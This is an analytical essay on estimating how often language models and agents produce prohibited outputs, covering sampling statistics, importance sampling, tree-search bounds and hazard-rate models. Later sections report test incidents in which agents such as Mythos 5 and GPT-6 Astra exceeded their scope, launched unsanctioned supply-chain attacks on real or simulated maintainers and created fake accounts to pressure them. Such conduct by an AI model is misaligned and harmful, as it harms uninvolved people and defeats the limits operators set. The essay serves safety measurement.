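Suppose that a model enters a bad mode with probability a at each step when it is outside, and leaves it with probability b at each step when it is inside. The expected wait for the first entry is 1/a steps, which does not depend on b. In the long run, the model must enter the mode as often as it leaves. If s is the share of time spent inside, then (1 − s)a = sb, so

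s = a/(a + b)

With a = 10⁻⁶:

| Exit probability b | Expected wait for first entry | Average stay | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million steps | 2 steps | 0.0002% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | 99.9% |

The argument for eventual certainty applies equally to both models, although one is almost always well behaved and the other almost never is. Nardo's conjecture amounts to the claim that b is far smaller for bad personas than for good ones. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* adds that longer context windows should make such modes "stickier", because a window full of hostile text is stronger evidence that more will follow. This is plausible, but based on intuition rather than measurement.

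Which of the two numbers matters depends on the harm. If the prohibited output is a password, only the first appearance matters, since that is enough to reveal it. If it is an insult, frequency matters, because a service that insults users twice in a million tokens does far less harm than one that produces mostly insults.

Ending responses greatly reduces the long-run share but does not change the expected wait for the first entry. Suppose that each response ends with probability 1/500 per token and the next one starts outside the bad mode. The model then leaves the mode with probability about 1/500 per token, even if b is 10⁻⁹. The long-run share falls from 99.9% to about 0.05%, while the expected wait is still a million tokens. An agent that carries its earlier text into the next task does not get this benefit, because the text that kept it in the bad mode is still in its context.

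## How likely prohibited responses are in measured models

If responses are independent and each has probability p of being prohibited, the first prohibited response takes an average of 1/p responses to appear, so estimating how long "eventually" is requires a value for p. Researchers have measured or bounded p for various models and prompts, and their estimates range from nearly one in two down to 5 × 10⁻¹².

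### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts, and sent each one 10,000 times to five openly available models at a temperature of 1.0. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. A small language model trained as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they generated one response per request with greedy decoding.

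| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, this is a rise from one request to 56. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so repeating the greedy test would not have revealed the other 55. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) likewise concludes that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk.

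If a request has a risk of 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 14,000, then 10,000 samples have about an even chance of including at least one harmful response. The 74% of requests reported for Llama-3.1-8B are therefore roughly those with a risk above that level. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

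Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes, and with 10,000 responses per request, even very rare mistakes matter. Suppose Olmo-3-7B never wrote a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flagged one response in 50,000. The judge would then flag at least one response for 18% of the requests, the same share as in the table. The false-alarm rate would have to be nearly seven times as high to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the lowest figures in the table are the least certain.

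### From a risk to a daily count

A footnote in the same paper imagines a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a risk of one in a million. It calculates the probability of at least one harmful output per day as a million times one in a million, which is 1. That product is the expected number of harmful outputs. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

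About 37% of days would have no harmful output, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. Multiplying the per-query risk by the number of queries closely approximates the chance of at least one harmful output only when the result is far below one. With 10,000 queries, it gives 1%, and the exact figure is 0.995%.

### What a test without failures leaves open

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 257 of the 313 requests in 10,000 attempts each. This does not mean that the risk for those requests is zero. The usual upper limit on a prompt's risk p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n responses are all harmless, falls to 2.5%. Nazeri and colleagues give the general formula, which comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

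upper limit = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

Here α is the error rate of the two-sided interval, 0.05 for a 95% interval. For n = 10,000 the limit is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The last column of the next table shows how many harmful responses a day this would mean if people sent the same prompt a billion times a day.

| Harmless responses, with no harmful one | Upper limit on the risk | Harmful responses a day at that limit |
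|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 36 million |
| 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 370,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |

Even if a test as large as a whole day's use finds no harmful responses, it cannot rule out a rate of about four a day. The true rate may be far lower or exactly zero, but the upper limit that the test sets on it stays above zero however many responses are sampled. Showing that an output is impossible therefore requires knowledge of the program, for example that it removes a token the output needs.

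If a test produces only a few harmful responses, the estimate of their probability is still imprecise. Ten harmful responses out of 10,000 give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a risk of one in a million by plain sampling takes many millions of responses. Importance sampling, an older statistical method, needs fewer because it draws them from a different model, one that writes harmful responses often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of a response x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the unsafe one, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The risk is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all responses, which one can rewrite as the sum of

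q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

This is an average over responses from the unsafe model, in which each harmful response counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). With k sampled responses x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is

(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

Suppose that only two responses, A and B, are harmful:

| Response | Original model | Unsafe model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
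| B | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |

A thousand draws from the unsafe model contain about 150 As and 50 Bs. Their weights add up to 150 × 0.0004 + 50 × 0.0008 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's risk. A thousand draws from the original model would contain no harmful response 90% of the time.

Angell and colleagues made the unsafe model by changing the original while it ran. They compared the network's internal vectors on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. If the unsafe model differs too much from the original, the estimate becomes unreliable because a few responses can have enormous weights in it. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe model write only the first tokens of a response. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests.

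The method has its own full-support condition, which is that the unsafe model must be able to write every harmful response the original can. Blending guarantees this. But if the unsafe model writes some kind of harmful response only once in a million draws, a sample of 500 will probably miss it, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

The method's estimates from 1,000 draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws are enough for risks of about 10⁻⁴. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where they used it to estimate how often two models would flatter the user or make up facts. The comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling had found nothing harmful, so the smallest estimates have no independent check. One of them is 5 × 10⁻¹², which plain sampling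 could confirm only with trillions of responses.

### Small changes of wording

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3, a model from the company xAI, to reword the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safety training. Grok-3 refused four of them, which left 309. The rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. These are the results for one request, which asked how to spread hostility towards foreigners:

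| Model | Risk, original wording | Risk, most harmful rewording | Average wait, original | Average wait, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 1.1 million responses | 5 responses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 7.7 million responses | 4 responses |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 5,000 responses | 2 responses |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. To check, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with a harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the higher estimates were not just due to chance.

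Some of it may come from changes in meaning. In one published example, a user admits wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording leaves out the trick. Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent, but a model may reasonably answer more often when a request sounds more innocent.

A risk measured on only one wording can lead to a very wrong estimate of how long a prohibited response will take to appear. Suppose users choose equally often among 25 wordings, one with a risk of 0.28 per response and the others with a risk of 10⁻⁷. The average risk is then about 1.1%, and the average wait is about 89 responses. Someone who had tested only one of the other 24 wordings would expect an average wait of ten million responses.

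### Lower bounds from a partly explored tree

Importance sampling gives an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the risk. They represent all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that starts from the empty response and branches at each step into every possible next token. Each path from the root ends in a complete response, and the per-response risk is the total probability of the harmful ones.

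With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, the tree contains about 10⁶⁴⁰ possible responses, too many to add up. But a partial search still gives a lower bound on the risk, because probabilities are never negative and the unexplored branches can't reduce the sum. For example, if a search finds two harmful responses with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, the risk is at least 4 × 10⁻⁹. The search can therefore use any heuristic, since a bad one lowers the bound but leaves it valid. Under the assumption that a response with a harmful beginning stays harmful, the search can also stop at that point and count the probability of the whole branch.

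To guide their search, Nazeri and colleagues compared the network's internal vectors on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The search followed partial responses that were both fairly probable and similar to the harmful ones. Each search could generate at most 1,000 tokens in total.

One experiment gave Phi-4 a request about a hazardous chemical and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The waits in the table are for a service that answers this one prompt a billion times a day.

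| Temperature | Lower bound on risk, top-k of 10 | Longest possible average wait | Lower bound on risk, top-k of 20 | Longest possible average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 120 years | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 90 years |
| 0.8 | 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 200,000 years | 6.79 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 40,000 years |
| 0.6 | 8.39 × 10⁻²³ | 33 billion years | 7.21 × 10⁻²² | 4 billion years |
| 0.4 | 3.59 × 10⁻³⁴ | 8 × 10²¹ years | 7.59 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
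| 0.2 | 0 | no limit | 0 | no limit |

The waits are upper limits, because the true risk may be much higher than the bound. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was asked about breaking into a wireless network. At a temperature of 1.0 and a top-k of 10, 4.7% of the sampled responses were harmful, but the bound was only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. At a billion responses a day, the average wait could be up to 5,300 years based on the bound, but it would be about 21 responses based on the sampled rate. The sample was small, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 16%, but even the low end is at least a trillion times the bound.

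For Phi-4 too, the bound leaves the size of the risk largely unknown. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling at a top-k of 10 found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 26%, which implies that only about 12 responses were sampled. At a temperature of 1.0, the two methods together put the risk between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 26%.

Temperature does not change the order of the tokens, so a top-k of 10 keeps the same ten tokens at every temperature. Every response that the search found at a temperature of 1.0 therefore still has a positive probability at 0.2, and the bounds of zero at 0.2 do not show that a harmful response is impossible.

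The softmax formula suggests how large the probability is at temperature 0.2. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each token's probability, relative to that of the most probable token, to the power 1/T. Applying the same power to the whole bound of 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ predicts the other positive values in the top-k 10 column to within a factor of five. At temperature 0.2, it predicts about 10⁻⁶⁸. A program that stored this number in the 32-bit format would round it to zero, which may explain the reported zero, but the search may also have missed the response.

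One route to a harmful answer began with an odd abbreviation that was improbable but consistently among the ten most probable tokens. Once the model sampled it, a harmful answer followed. Top-k sampling keeps such a token, but min-p might remove it.

### Limits on both sides

*BEAVER*, by Nalin Wadhwa and colleagues, uses a similar tree but calculates an upper limit on the risk as well as a lower one. The program always extends the most probable unfinished response. If confirmed harmless responses hold 60% of the probability, confirmed violations 5% and unfinished responses 35%, the risk is between 5% and 40%. Like the bound from Nazeri and colleagues, these limits are certain and do not depend on a confidence level.

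Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen3 models. They combined ordinary test requests with instructions written to make the models misbehave, and called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%. In a test of whether models reveal e-mail addresses from a leaked collection, each model did so with an average probability of about one half. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every model. The models differed more on toxic language, where at least 83% of the prompts were risky for three of them, while the lower limits for the two Qwen3 models were 14% and 26%.

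These risks are much higher than those in the experiments with plain requests, and a risky prompt takes fewer than ten responses on average to produce a violation. They apply to models under attack and to responses of only 16 to 32 tokens. The label "safe" only means a risk of at most 10%. At a 10% risk, a billion responses a day would include 100 million violations on average.

The method is poorly suited to proving that a risk is tiny, because too much probability is spread over very many improbable responses. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how the unresolved probability for Qwen3-4B on a code-writing task falls as the search deepens. About 1,160 runs of the network per prompt left 25% unresolved, and 6,100 left 15%. If that trend continued, reaching 0.1% would take about 200 billion runs. Sampling about 3,700 responses of 32 tokens takes only 118,000 runs. If none is harmful, this gives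 the same 0.1% upper limit on the risk, though with 97.5% confidence rather than certainty.

They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was still certifiably risky in 3.0% of cases for one model and 5.8% for the other. The test used only ten prompts, with 50 samples of reasoning each, but it suggests that a decision to refuse does not always carry over to the answer.

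All three methods need the model's token probabilities, and two also need its internal vectors. Outsiders who test a commercial model through an interface that returns only text have to rely on plain sampling, which has the limits described above.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Prompts in a deployment differ, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing a harmful response and the rest have almost none. A test with 1,000 prompts would include none of the dangerous ones about 99% of the time, but a service that receives a billion prompts a day would get about 10,000 of them and produce about 5,000 harmful responses.

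Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimate the risk p of every prompt in a small test, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts. The fitted line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by the same factor. In the following made-up example the factor is 0.75. The first two rows come from the test and the other two are forecasts:

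| Number of prompts | −ln p of the riskiest | Its risk p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 11.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 8.44 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They gave the prompts to two Claude models from 2024 and to the versions of these models before safety training. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes a single run of the network. This measure leaves out other wordings of the same answer, so it understates the probability of a harmful answer.

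A new method uses tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which assumes that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution, had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

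In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses to 10,000 prompts and checked them for key terms. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. They also forecast the probability that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce the harmful sentence. That probability could be high even though no single prompt was likely to produce it.

The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same source, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. The experiments also went no further than about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of prompts, but they have not checked this. If the fitted line continued to hold, the highest risk would approach one as the number of prompts grew. In the made-up example, it would pass one half at about 5 × 10¹³ prompts. This follows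 from the curve they chose and is not evidence that a prompt with such a high risk exists.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using their risk estimates for complete responses. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they appear to have divided the rewordings at random. If so, almost every request in the remaining 70% had other versions of itself in the 30%, and the result is little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for requests on new subjects.

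### Whole conversations

A user can also lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk for such conversations. It builds a network linking possible user messages that have similar meanings. A Markov chain on this network produces the sequence of messages, so that each follows naturally from the one before. The paper defines three ways of drawing a conversation, called "random node", "graph path" and "adaptive with rejection".

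They then sample conversations and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic response. The models tested included leading commercial ones, and the lower end of the interval reached 70% for the worst model. At that risk, the chance that five independent conversations all avoid a catastrophic response is at most 0.24%.

The 70% applies to conversations drawn from a network built to expose catastrophic answers, so it is not the risk in everyday use. It does show that some users of some models can get such an answer in their first or second conversation. Guaranteeing that a conversation stays safe is harder, because simply multiplying the guarantees for single turns gives a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of turns (*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, 2026).

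## Whether risk builds up at a constant rate over long runs

Researchers have measured most risks in single responses and short conversations, but an agent may take thousands of steps on one task. The simplest way to extend a measured risk to a long run is to assume that every step carries the same risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this assumption about errors in a well-known 2023 argument.

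### LeCun's argument

LeCun's target was autoregressive models, meaning those that write one token at a time. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, quotes the argument from his Twitter thread. The correct answers to a question form a tree, which branches wherever a correct answer could continue in more than one way. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves this tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

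(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 10⁻⁴, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability 90%, one of 10,000 tokens with probability 37%, and one of 100,000 tokens with probability 0.005%. LeCun concluded that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that the solution is a fluent model that is not autoregressive. He drew the same conclusion about harmful text, writing in his slides, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

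The formula is the survival probability for a constant hazard of e. The slides assume that errors are independent, but the formula is exact under a slightly weaker assumption, that every answer that is still correct has the same probability e of going wrong at the next token. This probability must be the same at token 10 and token 10,000, and for easy and hard questions. The formula also assumes that an answer that has gone wrong never recovers. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth.

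### Recovery and uneven rates

A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether it describes systems in which a verifier checks the model's work.

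This reply depends on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398. No, that's wrong, it's 408." If the whole text counts as a correct answer, the token "398" never left the tree, because a correct answer could still follow. Self-correction then doesn't invalidate the formula, but it makes e, the chance that a token leaves the tree, much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes.

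*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the constant rate instead. It proposes that a small number k of key tokens carry most of the risk:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 10⁻³ each, and the rest have a rate of 10⁻⁶. The text is correct with probability 90%, the same as if every token had the average rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Uneven rates within a text make almost no difference by themselves, because when the rates are small only their sum matters.

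The slower decay follows from the paper's claim that key tokens get sparser as texts get longer. If their number grows with the square root of the length, a text of a million tokens has 1,000 of them and a 14% chance of being correct, compared with 0.002% at the constant rate. If the number of key tokens stopped growing and the other rates fell fast enough, the sum would be finite, and by the divergence criterion an endless text could stay correct.

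Errors can also become more frequent as a task goes on. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with one right answer. They attribute mistakes to small inaccuracies in the attention step that accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, which they interpret as a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely fitted results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. If inaccuracies have to accumulate before a mistake occurs, the hazard should start low and rise, at least for a while. These tasks are too narrow to estimate a rate for harmful outputs, but the results show that a constant rate is not a safe default assumption.

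### Why recovery does not undo a prohibited output

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and corrects an existing mistake with probability 0.1 at each step. In the long run, its work contains an uncorrected mistake about 1% of the time. After 10,000 steps, there is a 99% chance that the work is currently correct, but only a 0.005% chance that the model has never made a mistake.

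LeCun's critics can rely on the 99% figure because a corrected mistake does not harm the final answer. But a later correction does not undo a prohibited output, so the relevant figure for that case is the 0.005%.

Recovery does help if it happens before the output counts as prohibited. If the prohibited set covers only what users see, a model that writes something prohibited in its hidden reasoning can still avoid a violation by leaving it out of the answer. Likewise, an agent can plan a harmful action and then drop the plan before acting on it.

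Experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggest that this kind of recovery is unreliable. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked real people over the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed this run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

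With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. A model that can recognise a harmful action may therefore still fail to recover, because it may not apply that judgement while it works.

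### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate fitted real agents fairly well. He used data on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Length here means the time a human would need. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, so its success rate halves with every additional half-life h:

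P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis. It adds a parameter k:

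P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For humans k was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 60% each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. For h = 1 hour, the formula gives these success rates:

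| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 85.9% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| 100 hours | about 10⁻²⁸ % | 0.002% | 2.2% |

Assuming a constant rate overestimates success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones. Estimates at the extremes remain uncertain. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict an agent will complete 99% of the time.

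All three curves approach zero as tasks get longer, so each implies that an agent given a long enough task almost surely fails. This implication follows from the formulas, and no finite set of data can confirm it.

The falling hazard also has two possible explanations. An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or tasks may differ in difficulty, so that agents fail early on the hard ones and mostly easy ones remain. METR's data cannot easily distinguish between these explanations because they show whether agents complete tasks of various lengths, not when in a run they fail.

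The difference matters when a long task is divided up. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that splitting a plan among several agents makes failure more likely, because each new agent starts at the high initial rate. In the table's example with k = 0.6, one agent completes a ten-hour task with probability 6.3%, but the probability that ten new agents all succeed at one hour each is 0.1%. If the tasks merely differ in difficulty, and the rate within each is constant, dividing the work doesn't change the probability of success.

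A failed task also differs from a prohibited output. An agent might fail harmlessly by giving up, or it might complete its task by attacking a third party. Ord's analysis shows how to test whether a rate is constant, but measuring the rate of harm requires other data.

### Tasks with different risks

Differences between tasks can bend the curve even if the risk within each task never changes. Suppose that 10% of tasks carry a risk of 10⁻³ per step and 90% carry a risk of 10⁻⁶. The average is about 10⁻⁴. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen task has produced a prohibited output:

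| Steps | Mixed risks | Every task at the average risk | 10% at 10⁻³, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 64% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 19% | 99.996% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% | 100% | 10% |

After 10,000 steps, nearly all the risky tasks have failed and nearly all the others have survived. The hazard among the surviving tasks has fallen from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, although no task has become safer. Applying the average risk to every task always overstates the probability of failure, because the risky tasks raise the average but each can fail only once, however high its risk.

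A 100-step test could not distinguish the three columns. Someone who measured a 1% failure rate in such a test and assumed constant risk would predict a 64% rate after 10,000 steps, but the true figure might be 10%.

In the last column, the probability never rises above 10%, because 90% of tasks carry no risk. The probability also depends on whether an operator repeats one task or keeps taking new ones. With the mixed risks in the first column, ten runs of 10,000 steps on the same task produce a prohibited output with probability 19%, compared with 68% for ten runs on ten randomly chosen tasks. A service that accepts new tasks forever will produce a prohibited output with probability one, even if 90% of the tasks carry no risk.

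### Unrequested attacks by agents

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own report on its follow-up tests, gives rates for a serious kind of harm. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target uses. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Their instructions did not ask for a supply-chain attack. Other language models simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk, and the researchers switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

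The test ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

If runs are independent, the probability of at least one attack in ten runs is 97% for GPT-6 Astra (1 − 0.708¹⁰) and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 − 0.937¹⁰). These figures are right for ten scenarios drawn at random from a large set of similar ones, but an operator who starts ten agents will often give them the same task and instructions. If some scenarios always led GPT-6 Astra to attack and the others never did, ten runs of one scenario chosen at random would include an attack 29% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's overall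 attack rate is therefore compatible with a probability of anywhere from 29% to 97% for ten runs of the same scenario.

In ten scenarios that had produced many attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it attacked in 4 of 49. At these rates, ten independent runs would include at least one attack with probability 99.9% without the sentence and 57% with it. If an operator leaves the sentence out, all of their runs carry the higher risk.

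The rates also differ between models. In the July incident, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for most of it. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the simulated test on eight models, with a slightly higher result for GPT-6 Astra than before. The last column assumes that runs of the same model are independent:

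| Model | Runs with an attack | At least one attack in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 52% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.5% | 40% |

Applying the average rate of 13.5% to every run gives a 77% chance of at least one attack in ten runs. The chance is 40% for an operator who picks one of the eight models at random and uses it for all ten runs. If the two models with no recorded attacks carried no risk, the operator's chance could never exceed 75%, however many runs there were. But we can't conclude that a model carries no risk because no attacks were recorded in testing.

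None of these rates applies directly to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, which may have made it more likely to attack. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in a test of their alignment, which may have made them less likely to. The models' ranking also depends on the tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in the company's own alignment tests.

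The hazard of such an attack cannot be constant within a run. An agent typically has to find an outside target, write malicious code and create a false identity before it can submit anything, so the hazard starts near zero and rises as the agent completes these steps. Some runs used up their budget while the agent was still trying to open an account. Souly and colleagues therefore regard their rates as lower bounds on the rates in longer runs.

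How much a longer run would increase the risk of an attack depends on why the agent has not attacked yet. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an e-mail account, and an agent with more time has more chances to get past these. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. That reason may hold for the rest of the run, but it can also weaken. In the reconstruction of the July incident, Mythos 5 became more likely to claim that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked, although the evidence did not support this.

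## Banning outputs that can be specified exactly

Even if a prohibited output is improbable, a process that never stops can produce it with probability one. A hard constraint, a rule the program enforces while it chooses tokens, can reduce that probability to exactly zero, however long the process runs. This works for any prohibited set that a finite automaton can recognise, such as the set of all texts that contain a string from a finite ban list.

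### Recognising a banned string

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to a fixed table as it processes a text symbol by symbol. To recognise texts that contain "cat", it needs four states:

| State | Text so far | Next letter c | Next letter a | Next letter t | Any other letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not end in "c" or "ca" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
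| 1 | ends in "c" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ends in "ca" | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | contains "cat" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton needs only four states, however long the text is. It runs outside the language model, so it recognises a banned string even if the string's beginning has dropped out of the context window. A list of 1,000 banned strings of 20 characters each needs at most about 20,000 states, which a computer can handle easily.

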